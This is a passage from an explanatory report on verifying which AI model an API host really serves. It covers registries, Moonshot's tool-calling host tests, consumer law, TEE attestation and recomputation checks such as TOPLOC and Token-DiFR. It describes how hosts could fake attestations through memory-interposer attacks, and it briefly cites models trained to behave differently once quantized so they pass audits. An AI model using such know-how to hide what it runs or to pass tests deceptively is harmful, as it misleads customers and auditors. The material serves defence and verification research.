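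This duty is aimed at wrappers, whose operators breach it if they hide the underlying model. But operators write the notice themselves, and the public lists contain no hash linking a filing number to particular weights. An app could display a famous model's number and send its requests to a cheaper model, much as the Ozempic counterfeiters copied serial numbers from genuine packs.

Some officials have a reason to consult the list. A development zone in Beijing (北京经济技术开发区) offers to pay up to half the cost of using an AI model, with a 5 million yuan limit. Its guide for applicants, *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*, requires the model service to be on the national list and forbids reselling it.

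The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Each entry must include the system's trade name, a reference that makes it traceable, and a status such as "recalled". A registry for verifying models would need fields like these, but here they describe the finished product, and an entry does not have to include a hash of the model inside it. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models, but this does not show a user which model a host is running.

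In the United States, Utah and California require some businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, but not which model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* similarly requires anyone who uses Claude for medical advice, for example, to tell the patient that AI was involved, but states that they need not identify Claude.

### How Moonshot tests its hosts

A developer of open-weight models can check hosts itself because it has the genuine model, and it has reason to, since its reputation suffers when a host runs the model badly. Moonshot AI began doing this in 2025, after users complained that Kimi K2 handled tools well at some hosts and poorly at others. In the test, described in *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot sends 4,000 requests to each host and to its own endpoint, and the model has to decide each time whether to call a tool.

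The first measure is whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. If *H* is the number of requests on which the host's copy calls a tool, *M* is the number for Moonshot's, and *B* is the number on which both do, the score is

F1 = 2*B*/(*H* + *M*).

A host that always agreed with Moonshot would score 100%. Moonshot's own endpoint averaged only 84% against itself for one version of K2 and 76% for K2 Thinking, because token selection is partly random. Moonshot therefore set the pass marks at 80% and 73%. The second measure is the share of tool calls whose contents follow the required format, so a call with a missing field, for example, would fail.

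The table shows some of the results from 15 November 2025.

| Model and host | Tool calls in 4,000 requests | F1 | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 0905, Moonshot | 1,274 | reference | 100% |
| K2 0905, Fireworks | 1,453 | at least 80% | 100% |
| K2 0905, Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 71.96% |
| K2 0905, Groq | 1,042 | 69.52% | 100% |
| K2 0905, Nebius | 644 | 50.60% | 84.47% |
| K2 Thinking, Moonshot | 1,958 | reference | 100% |
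| K2 Thinking, NovitaAI | 1,778 | 72.22% | 96.46% |
| K2 Thinking, Chutes | 3,657 | 68.10% | 83.05% |

Nebius and Chutes went wrong in opposite ways. Solving the formula for *B* gives about 485 shared calls at Nebius, so its copy made only 38% of the calls that Moonshot's did. The copy at Chutes called a tool on 91% of requests. Its F1 of 68.10% looks close to the pass mark, but an endpoint that called a tool every single time would score

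2 × 1,958/(4,000 + 1,958) = 65.7%.

NovitaAI missed the mark by less than a point, and a second run might have reversed that verdict.

These scores are weak evidence of whether a host has changed the weights. Six entries for K2 0905 had format scores between 71.96% and 76.00%. Two were vLLM and SGLang, free programs that many hosts use to serve models, and the other four were commercial hosts. Such similar scores suggest a fault in shared software. This fits with Moonshot's advice to hosts, which was to update their software, correct how they label earlier tool calls, and use software that forces each call into the right format. The last fix can raise the format score to 100% without improving the model's decisions, which may be why Groq had perfect formatting and still failed on F1.

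vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts how an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and at first got far fewer valid tool calls than the 1,286 from Moonshot's endpoint. The engineer traced much of the gap to errors in how the software prepared prompts and read tool calls. Baseten, one of the four hosts with low format scores, later acknowledged that success with tools varies widely between hosts and described what a host can do about it at each stage.

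Moonshot replaced the test with a broader one when it released Kimi K2.6. In Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company traces many odd benchmark scores to misused sampling settings, which it dealt with by enforcing the right values at its own endpoint. It then noticed a large gap on one benchmark between its own endpoint and other companies', and further tests showed that such gaps were widespread. The new test has six parts:

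1. A preliminary check of the settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains that it sends forbidden values, such as a different temperature, and the host should refuse them. A host has to pass before the other tests begin.
2. A five-minute test of reading text in images.
3. A harder test of image understanding.
4. The AIME mathematics problems, whose long answers can reveal memory faults and losses from quantization that short answers hide.
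5. The tool-calling test.
6. A programming test, which Moonshot has not released for others to run.

Moonshot also promised a public leaderboard and early access to new models, so that hosts could find faults before customers did.

This kind of testing has a conflict of interest, because Moonshot sells access to Kimi and grades its competitors against its own endpoint. The published test data cover half of the tool-calling questions, which lets outsiders repeat part of the work but also lets a host recognise those questions. Because the tests measure performance, a host that compressed the model with little loss would pass. A performance check may be what most customers want, but it would not satisfy a researcher who needs to know exactly which model answered.

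### Precision labels and permission to resell

OpenRouter's quantization labels let customers choose hosts by precision, but the labels are unverified until somebody tests them. In a mirrored copy of the Hacker News thread *Kimi vendor verifier*, the operator of another gateway said it had removed hosts that made false claims about quantization, though this account is unconfirmed.

A correct label can also mislead customers. OpenRouter's *Provider Variance* reports tests of DeepSeek 3.1 at several hosts. DeepInfra was the only one running it at 4 bits, but its score was close to the others', so a customer who filtered out 4-bit hosts would have rejected a good one. OpenRouter planned to test hosts soon after each open-weight release, share the results with them privately, remove those outside an acceptable range, and restore them once they fixed the problem. The threat of removal would give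 hosts a financial reason to improve, but customers wouldn't see the test results.

The first thing to check about a closed model is whether the seller has permission to offer it. Anthropic's policy forbids customers to "resell, proxy, or otherwise provide access to Claude through unauthorized means". It mentions services that send requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent the product or client in use. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes in the latest version, which took effect on 12 November, as clarifications of existing rules. Anthropic can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off an account that breaks the policy.

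The policy targets people who misuse access to Claude. A relay that sends a request to a cheap Qwen model and calls the answer Claude is not using Anthropic's service for that request, so Anthropic has no account to suspend. Anthropic would have to rely on trademark law, and the relay's customers would still have to work out that they had been deceived. Suspension can also hurt buyers, who may lose money they prepaid to a relay.

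The policy mentions "authorized resellers", and Anthropic's documentation names the large cloud platforms that sell Claude. But no leading developer appears to publish a complete list of resellers that software could check. Such a list would take little effort to make and would expose most of the relays at once, although a relay could falsely claim to buy from a company on it.

### What a deceived buyer can claim

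US law bans deceptive trade practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their choice. Selling a small model under the name of an expensive one would probably meet this test, because the name determines the price. Undisclosed quantization is a harder case, since the name of an open-weight model rarely specifies a precision. 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, raises the possibility that a company could still break the rule if it buries the disclosure in its documentation and makes the worse option the default.

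Customers cannot sue under the FTC's statute, so they need a state consumer law or a contract. 商傳媒 cites legal experts who say that AI access usually counts as a service, while traditional warranty rules cover goods. Buyers therefore depend heavily on the contract's wording, and a promise of "access to leading models" gives them almost nothing to enforce. A business could instead ask for a fixed model identifier, a minimum precision, notice of changes, and the right to run tests and end the contract if the endpoint fails them.

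European consumers have stronger rights. EU law bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics or commercial origin. A 2019 directive also requires a digital service to match its description in the contract. If it doesn't, the consumer can have the fault corrected and, if that fails, pay less or end the contract. If a fault appears during a subscription or other continuing service, the seller has to prove that the service matched the contract. The student with the tutoring app could therefore complain to the app's maker, which would need records from its router and host to defend itself. The directive does not protect companies that buy AI for their own business.

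As of late 2026, there seem to be no public cases of a court or regulator penalising a company for serving a different language model through an endpoint from the one it named. The FTC's 2025 case against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, came fairly close. The agency alleged that Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate, when it scored 53% on general text because its model had been trained only on academic writing. In China, the market regulator published five cases of unfair competition in AI in February 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所. Some involved companies that traded on the names of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which a regulator can establish from the advertising without finding out which model produced the answers.

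A claim about substitution needs better evidence. Wu and colleagues found relays with very poor scores but did not accuse any of them of substitution, because other faults could explain the results. The losses are also often small. If a company pays $1,000 for answers worth $100, its direct loss of $900 would not pay for a lawyer and a statistician. Many unofficial resellers have no verifiable identity, so the customer may have nobody to sue.

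Not knowing which model produced an output can cause problems in court even when nobody has cheated. US evidence rules allow a party to authenticate a computer system's output by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. That is difficult if a router chose the model and nobody recorded which one.

### Would a registry help?

A registry would help most by supporting other checks. A two-sample test needs the right reference model and a list of configurations that count as honest, and a registry entry could supply both. Someone building a fingerprint profile needs a host known to run the genuine model. A list of authorised hosts would have helped Parikh, whose profile of one Mistral model included answers from an endpoint that later failed to match it.

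A registry would also make recalls possible. A developer that discovers poisoned training data after signing a model cannot withdraw the signature from every copy, so those copies will still pass the signature check. If hosts check the registry before loading a model, the developer can mark the version as withdrawn there, and the hosts will refuse to load it.

But this works only for models in the registry. Fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face name a base model, even though filling in that field takes seconds, so volunteers who convert models are unlikely to complete a longer form. Entries can also be false. A host could register 16-bit precision and run 4-bit weights, or a developer could publish a commitment for one closed model and serve another, so somebody still has to test whether each company serves what it registered.

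Somebody also has to check the list. Pharmacists skipped scans when scanning slowed them down, and customers who send thousands of requests a day won't look up each one manually. Software could check automatically, but an attacker could block the registry's reply. Web browsers used to ask whether a website's security certificate had been withdrawn, and most carried on if they got no reply, so an attacker who blocked it could keep using a withdrawn certificate. One remedy is to make registry entries expire unless the developer renews them. If entries lasted a week, a host cut off from the registry would stop accepting a withdrawn version within seven days, but a registry failure lasting longer than a week could stop honest hosts too.

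Cost is a reasonable objection to parts of the plan. Moonshot's full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, one run costs $480, and testing 20 hosts every month would cost about $115,000 a year. A well-funded company can afford this, but a university group that releases a model for free cannot. The basic entry is much cheaper, because the developer's software already computes the hashes when it signs the model. A registry could require only the identity, hash and status, and leave performance tests to routers and large customers, who have their own reasons to pay for them.

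Central control is a more serious worry. China requires providers to file many services before offering them to the public, so the authority that keeps the list also decides who may operate. A private registry run by the largest developers could shut out competitors by delaying their entries. It would be safer if developers signed their own entries, several organisations published copies in public logs, and the registry only confirmed who published which file. Regulators could still ban a model, but they would have to do so openly under their own rules.

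Small open-weight developers might suffer even under a voluntary system, because cautious customers could treat a missing entry as a sign of fraud. The people who retrain and convert models are often anonymous, and some have good reasons to stay that way. A registry could accept a pseudonym tied to a lasting key, to show that the same person published two versions without revealing who they are. Pseudonyms would be less useful to customers who want somebody to hold responsible, and a company choosing a model for medical advice might reasonably insist on a named developer.

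## Hardware attestation of the running model

A customer can look up the hash of Llama 3.3 70B in a registry, but a host can register that hash and run something else. Some processors can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software and data they have loaded, using a secret key that the host is not supposed to be able to read. A customer who accepts an attestation therefore relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the server's owner.

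### A protected area inside the processor

The owner of an ordinary server controls its hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines. The owner can use it to read or change anything in a virtual machine's memory, including a model's weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that blocks this access. On current servers it usually covers a whole virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the hypervisor never receives. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

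Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* says that a trusted execution environment (TEE) disables debugging features such as breakpoints, which would let the owner pause a program and alter it. The TEE can also produce a signed proof that it is running the expected code.

### One attested request

Cai and colleagues built an endpoint that attests to its model, and Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models, sells access to such endpoints. The steps below follow a request for Llama 3.3 70B and combine both designs with the fresh random number used in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

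1. The host downloads one exact revision of the weights, packs it into a read-only disk image and reduces the image to a single 32-byte root hash. Anyone can repeat this with the public weights and compare the result.
2. The host starts a protected virtual machine. The processor hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up settings. The settings include the root hash, so this measurement depends on the weights before the machine has loaded them.
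3. The machine reads the weights from disk. The operating system checks each block against the root hash and returns an error if they don't match.
4. Software inside the TEE creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
5. The customer's software sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and a hash of the public key.
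6. The customer's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches the published value.
7. The customer's software uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection and sends the question. Only the machine described in the report can decrypt it.

The third step has low enough overhead to apply to every read. Tinfoil's software splits the weights into blocks of 4 kilobytes, or about 34 million blocks for a 140-gigabyte model. It combines their hashes as a public log does, but in groups of 128 instead of pairs, so four rounds reduce 34 million hashes to one. The stored hashes add about 0.8% to the size of the model.

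*Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) describes client software from Tinfoil that automatically checks the attestation for customers and keeps the usual request format.

An attestation identifies the weight file exactly, so it detects even the 8-bit copies that statistical tests often miss. Rounding and batching cause no false alarms because the check doesn't involve the model's outputs.

The attestation report describes a machine, but a customer may later need evidence about a single answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* adds a second signed record that links the output to the hash of the weights, the customer's input and the system prompt. A customer could show this record to a court in a dispute with the host.

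### What goes wrong when a step is missing

Each step blocks a different kind of cheating.

| Missing step | What a dishonest host could do |
|---|---|
| Including the weights in the measurement | Run the approved software with a cheaper model |
| Comparing the measurement with a published value | Run any software it likes and present a genuine signature for it |
| Sending a fresh random number | Reuse an old report after obtaining that machine's private key |
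| Tying the connection's key to the report | Show one machine's report and answer from another |
| Checking that debugging is off | Read or change the model in memory |

It is easy to leave the weights out of an attestation by mistake, because the processor measures a virtual machine's contents at launch and the weights are usually loaded from disk afterwards. A host could start the approved server software and have it load Llama 3.1 8B from a folder named after the 70B model. The customer would get the wrong model even though the signature, the software's hash, the random number and the key were all correct.

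Tinfoil's design makes the wrong weights impossible to load. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a different solution, in which the server software hashes whatever weights it loads and adds the hash to the attestation. The wrong model can run, but the customer can see that its hash is wrong. The customer trusts this hash because the processor has measured the software that computed it, and anyone can read that software's source code.

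Checking the developer's signature on the weight file before loading it is not enough because, as Tinfoil points out, a malicious hypervisor could change the disk's contents after the check. The root hash also has to cover any adapter.

For a closed model, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one set of secret weights and checking that their hash never changes. This would expose an unannounced update or a later switch to a compressed copy. It wouldn't show that the original hash belonged to the right model, so the developer would still have to publish a commitment.

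Developers can also use attestation to protect closed weights from a host. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a setup in which the developer sends the host encrypted weights and releases the key only to a machine that has passed attestation. The user then checks the same machine before sending any data. A host that never sees the weights unencrypted cannot secretly make a 4-bit copy of them, although it could still try to serve another model.

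### Machines that pass the prompt on

A machine can pass attestation without running a model. Its software could be a small program that forwards each prompt to a cheap endpoint elsewhere and returns the answer, and the attestation would correctly show that a genuine TEE was running that program. Customers are protected only if somebody has read the program's source code, confirmed that it produces the published measurement, and checked that the program runs the model itself.

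Some services need to forward prompts to spread requests over many machines. Tinfoil's *Simple Attestation Architecture* describes two servers, one that routes the request and one that runs the model. Both run inside TEEs and present evidence before any data moves. If only the routing server did so, the customer would know that the expected software had received the prompt, but not which model had answered it.

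The link between an attestation and a connection has also proved hard to secure. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the two together, and none stopped an attack in which the customer verifies a legitimate server but encrypts data for a malicious one. The flaw affected several products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI. SC Media traces it to the protocol's focus on which software a server runs rather than where the server is.

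Intermediaries cause a further problem. The student using the tutoring app sees only the app, so the app's maker or its router would normally check the attestation. The student would still have to trust the app to send the question unchanged and display the answer it received. A signed record for each answer would help only if the app passed it on and the student's own device checked it.

### The GPU's part

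Large models run mainly on GPUs, so a TEE that covered only the CPU would leave the weights exposed. A host could load the genuine weights from disk, pass every check, and then change the weights in the GPU's memory.

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode that works together with Intel's TDX. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains how. The GPU starts in a protected state, and the hardware and its software encrypt everything that travels between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs. Links between GPUs need protection because a model with 140 gigabytes of weights doesn't fit on one 80-gigabyte H100. The GPU releases the keys for its connection only after it passes attestation. The customer's software therefore has to check two reports, one for the CPU's virtual machine and one for the GPU.

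The CPU and GPU attestation reports must also come from the same computer. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke the CPU's attestation, then presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. The GPU report was genuine, but the GPU it described was not doing the computation.

Song objects that this approach works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that serves one model on several kinds of chip could offer attestation for only part of its traffic.

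### Systems built for privacy and systems that prove identity

Some of the best-known TEE services exist to protect users' data. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 so that its devices could send personal data to its servers for AI processing without Apple being able to read it. Each device encrypts its request so that only servers whose software appears in a public log can read it. Meta makes a similar promise to WhatsApp users about its Private Processing service. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) discusses whether such systems fit with end-to-end encrypted messaging, a question about who can read the messages.

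A private service doesn't have to prove which model it uses. A user who asks for a summary of a conversation usually hasn't chosen or paid for a particular model, and the company can replace the model without breaking its promise of privacy. Anthropic's paper is also about confidentiality, of the user's data and the model's weights. The same hardware could be used to prove a model's identity, but the operator would have to bind the weights to the attestation and publish the hash of each named model's weights.

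According to its documentation, Tinfoil publishes its configuration, including the root hash of each model, in a public code repository and records the resulting measurements in an append-only log. A customer can look up a model's hash by name and compare it with the attestation. When Tinfoil described this system in February 2026, it said it had not seen any other host offer as strong a guarantee. This is a vendor's opinion of its competitors, but it suggests that proof of a model's identity was rare at the time.

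Attestation could also connect a model to its safety tests, a link that Abraham and Bucknall found missing at all the companies they examined. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a TEE runs an agreed set of tests on a model and signs the score together with the model's hash. When the model later answers a user, a second attestation links the model, the score, the prompt and the answer, which shows the user that the answer came from the tested model.

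The design also lets the auditor test a quantized copy and treat its score as an approximation of the full model's. This is reasonable when the developer is honest, but Egashira and colleagues trained models whose behaviour changed after quantization, so a dishonest developer might be able to prepare a quantized copy that passes tests the full model would fail.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has worked with Tinfoil on a system for outside evaluations. The auditor supplies the test and the developer supplies the weights (Tinfoil, 2026). The weights never leave the TEE, and the auditor receives only the results. This could let outsiders examine a closed model without receiving its weights.

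### How much speed it costs

Recent measurements of the slowdown range from almost none to more than a third. The table gives the loss of throughput, the number of tokens a machine produces per second. Throughput matters most to a host because customers pay by the token.

| Study | Hardware | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 3 8B, one request at a time | 15.4% |
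| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 3 8B, 64 requests at once | 2.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3 30B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, well configured | about 1.5% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Standard software, no adjustments | about 35% to 39% |

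Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, divide the gap by the slower speed, which gives losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models. The table divides it by the normal speed, as Cai and colleagues do. Users would also notice a longer wait for the first token. Wang and colleagues measured increases of 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen, while Cai and colleagues measured 9% to 16%.

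Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low overhead figures, but they explain what causes the slowdown. The calculations run at almost full speed. The delay comes mainly from encrypted communication, because each instruction that the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, producing a token took about 181 instructions. Sending them one by one made each step take 2.4 times as long as normal, while bundling them made it only 4% slower. A host can therefore avoid most of the slowdown by configuring its software to bundle instructions.

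Checking the weights also slows loading. Tinfoil measured an increase of about 80% in loading time when reading a model from a fast disk, but a server usually loads its model only once. The check doesn't affect speed after the weights reach the GPU.

These slowdowns are too small to explain on their own why so few hosts attest to their models. A host that loses 3% of its throughput could recover the lost revenue by raising its price from $1.00 to about $1.03 per million tokens.

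### Attacks on the memory

The most serious objection to attestation is that researchers have repeatedly made false attestations pass. Several of the attacks exploit a compromise in how processors encrypt memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, an earlier TEE design for personal computers protected at most 512 megabytes. To protect as much as a terabyte on servers, the designers gave up some protection against changes to memory and against replay, in which an attacker puts back old contents. The attacks show that the hardware often fails to detect replay, although Asad and Grunseid list replay among the tampering it detects.

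An eavesdropper can also exploit the encryption on these servers because the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value. Suppose the eavesdropper learns that a zero at one address is encrypted as 9C. Whenever 9C appears at that address again, the eavesdropper can tell, without breaking the encryption, that the memory holds a zero.

Three attacks from 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. One of them, Battering RAM, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025) describes how the researchers recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and wrote it back to memory while an altered machine was starting. AMD's security processor then attested that the altered machine was genuine.

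WireTap and TEE.fail only observed memory traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that WireTap also targeted DDR4 and that the researchers extended it to the newer DDR5. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues used the repeated values to extract the key that authenticates an Intel processor's attestations, even though the processor had all its security updates and counted as fully trusted. With this key, they could sign any report they wanted on any computer. They ran a chatbot interface without a TEE, and it still passed both Intel's and Nvidia's checks.

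DDRop followed in September 2026. Its interposer tampers instead of listening, making the memory ignore some of the processor's writes so that the old contents stay in place. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, whose owner cannot tell that the latest line is missing. They used the attack on Intel servers to replace the measurement of a virtual machine they had altered with that of an approved one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it was the first active attack of this kind to work on DDR5.

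The Mior attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, which became public in November 2026, needs no interposer. XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls it software-only. As the machine starts, the attacker diverts part of the security processor's work to a plug-in device, such as a graphics card, and leaves some memory protections off. In a laboratory test, the researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, which then passed as harmless. They tested one AMD processor and consider two earlier generations potentially affected.

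| Attack | What the attacker needs | Cost of equipment | False claim it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Limited physical access to a DDR4 server | Under €50 | An altered AMD virtual machine is genuine |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Any computer is a protected Intel machine |
| DDRop, 2026 | One brief visit and control of the server's software | $159 in parts | The attacker's own Intel virtual machine is an approved one |
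| Mior, 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, and a plug-in device | No interposer | An altered AMD virtual machine is an approved one |

The price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the university where researchers developed it. These figures leave out the skilled work of designing the attacks. However, the DDRop team has published its circuit designs and code, so others could copy them.

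### How the chipmakers responded

Intel and AMD consider attacks that require physical access out of scope for their products. Intel took this position on Battering RAM and WireTap and repeated it in its statement on TEE.fail. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide any fix. A software update could not fix the underlying problem. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with such an update.

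AMD responded to Mior because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a server owner who controls the firmware. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD lists a first firmware fix dated 12 August and planned to give server makers a second in December. Customers will depend on hosts to install these updates, so customers' software needs to check the firmware version in each attestation and reject old versions.

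The same article covers Skyfall, a second attack on AMD servers, which lets a malicious hypervisor read secrets from a protected virtual machine but not change its memory. Even so, a host that read the private key for the customer's connection could impersonate the attested machine and answer with any model.

### When the suspect owns the machine

Excluding physical attacks makes sense for ordinary cloud computing. A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company mainly fears hackers and dishonest employees. The company has guards and cameras, and because it has a reputation to protect, it has little reason to open its own servers to attack a customer.

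A customer who wants to verify a model suspects the host itself. If the host owns the server, it can open the case at any time, choose its own firmware and take months over an attack. Chuang and colleagues criticise other services for using TEEs to remove the need to trust the operator, when the chips rely on the operator for physical security. A host with a stolen key can produce attestations that look genuine, whatever model it is running.

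Such a host could sign a report with the measurement for Llama 3.3 70B, include the customer's own random number, and attach a key of its choice. It could then answer with Llama 3.1 8B, and every check in the attested request would succeed. It could also use one stolen key to sign reports for many servers. If the substitution saved $0.50 per million tokens, the host would recover the cost of $1,000 of equipment after two billion tokens.

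There is no public evidence that any AI host has forged an attestation. Doing so takes more skill than changing a model name and would be much harder to explain away as a mistake. Attestation therefore still makes cheating harder, but it is weaker evidence of which model is running when the host is determined to cheat and owns its hardware than when the host is careless.

Customers can get better protection if one company hosts the model and another owns the machine. Chuang and colleagues describe two measures that some TEE services have begun to adopt: verifying that a server is in a secure data centre, and accepting only specific processors known to be in one. A small host that rents protected machines from a large cloud company cannot open them or control their hypervisor, so it would need that company's help to forge an attestation.

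This separation doesn't exist when a cloud company sells models on its own servers, or when a developer runs its own data centres. Their customers could ask an independent inspector to confirm where the processors are and who has access to them. Statistical tests can provide a second check, since a forged attestation doesn't make a small model answer like a large one. A host that forged an attestation to hide 8-bit weights might pass both checks.

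## Checking by recomputation

Anyone who holds a model's weights can check an answer by running the model again, without trusting the host's hardware. The host attaches a small record of the computation to each answer, such as a few of the model's intermediate values. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting values with the host's.

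### Why checking costs less than generating

A host has to generate tokens one at a time and read all the model's weights from memory for each. For a single customer's 500-token answer from Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits, it reads 140 gigabytes 500 times, or 70 terabytes. The checker already has the answer, so it can process all 500 tokens together and read the weights once. At each position the model uses only the text up to that point, so the checker gets the same numbers as the host, apart from rounding.

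Hosts narrow this gap by serving many customers with each read. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a checker in practice processes three to five times as many tokens per second as a host generates. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation in a system that uses volunteers' machines.

### TOPLOC's 258-byte record

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, take their record from the hidden vector, the list of numbers from which a model computes its scores for the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B this vector has 4,096 numbers, so keeping all of them for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes. TOPLOC needs 258 bytes:

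1. Once every 32 tokens, the host picks out the 128 numbers in the hidden vector that are furthest from zero.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through 128 points, using each number's position in the vector as *x* and its value as *y*. The record consists of the polynomial's 128 coefficients, at two bytes each, and two bytes of settings.
3. The checker runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and finds its own 128 largest numbers.
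4. It puts their positions into the host's polynomial and compares the results with its own values.

The polynomial saves space because the host doesn't have to send the positions. Suppose the two largest numbers are 10 at position 3 and 16 at position 5. The line *y* = 3*x* + 1 passes through both, so the host sends only 3 and 1. A checker with the same model finds its largest numbers at the same positions and uses the line to recover 10 and 16. A different model would usually have its largest numbers at other positions, where the line would give the wrong values.

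TOPLOC uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. Ong and colleagues compared two runs of the same model at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers. The exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size, matched in 99.5% of the 128 largest numbers and in 91.5% of all 4,096 numbers.

The checker still has to allow for some rounding. For models running at 16 bits, it rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it compares the remaining digits on a scale from 0 to 127, and rejects the record if the mean difference is more than 10 or the median difference is more than 8. Ong and colleagues chose these limits after measuring the largest differences between honest runs on different GPUs and software. In their tests on three small open-weight models, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt and precision, and accepted every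 honest run.

Karvonen and colleagues object that a single set of limits for all models misses minor changes such as quantization. When they fitted the limits to each model, they could detect 4-bit weights from TOPLOC's records within a few tokens. The records therefore contained enough information to detect quantization, but the general limits were too loose.

Making the records takes little extra computation. Jaghouar and colleagues used TOPLOC to check text that strangers' machines generated for training a 32-billion-weight model, and TOPLOC reduced the machines' output by about 1%. *TensorCommitments* (2026) lists 141 milliseconds of extra work for TOPLOC on an answer that takes about ten seconds to generate, and proposes an alternative record a quarter of the size.

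A host can still cheat by letting a small model write the answer and then running the large model over it once to make a valid record. This costs the host less than generating the answer with the large model. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also check the probability that the large model gives each chosen token. If a small model wrote the text, many of these probabilities are close to zero.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

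Token-DiFR, the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, checks the choice of tokens directly and needs no record beyond the answer. Software chooses tokens with random numbers that it computes from a starting value called a seed, so a checker with the same seed gets the same random numbers. In the most common procedure, the software adds a random amount *g<sub>i</sub>* to the score of each token and picks the token with the highest total,

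*s<sub>i</sub>* + *T* *g<sub>i</sub>*.

Suppose the checker's totals are 5.4 for "blue", 5.3 for "red" and 2.4 for "green", so it expects "blue". If the host returned "red", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If the host returned "green", the gap is 3.0, which rounding would very rarely cause. The checker caps extreme gaps, then averages all the gaps over many tokens.

When the host and checker run the same model, more than 98% of their tokens match. The table shows how well the average gap separated unaltered from altered versions of Qwen3 30B. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

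| Change | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored results from earlier tokens at 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Evidence builds slowly because a slightly altered model still picks the expected token more than 95% of the time. Still, Karvonen and colleagues report that Token-DiFR detects 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, but that the rank-based test, which compares only text, could not reliably detect them at all.

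A host running a 4-bit model can defeat a test based on average probability by adjusting the temperature until its answers are, on average, as probable as the genuine model's. This doesn't defeat Token-DiFR, because the host still has to return the particular tokens that the shared seed and the genuine weights produce.

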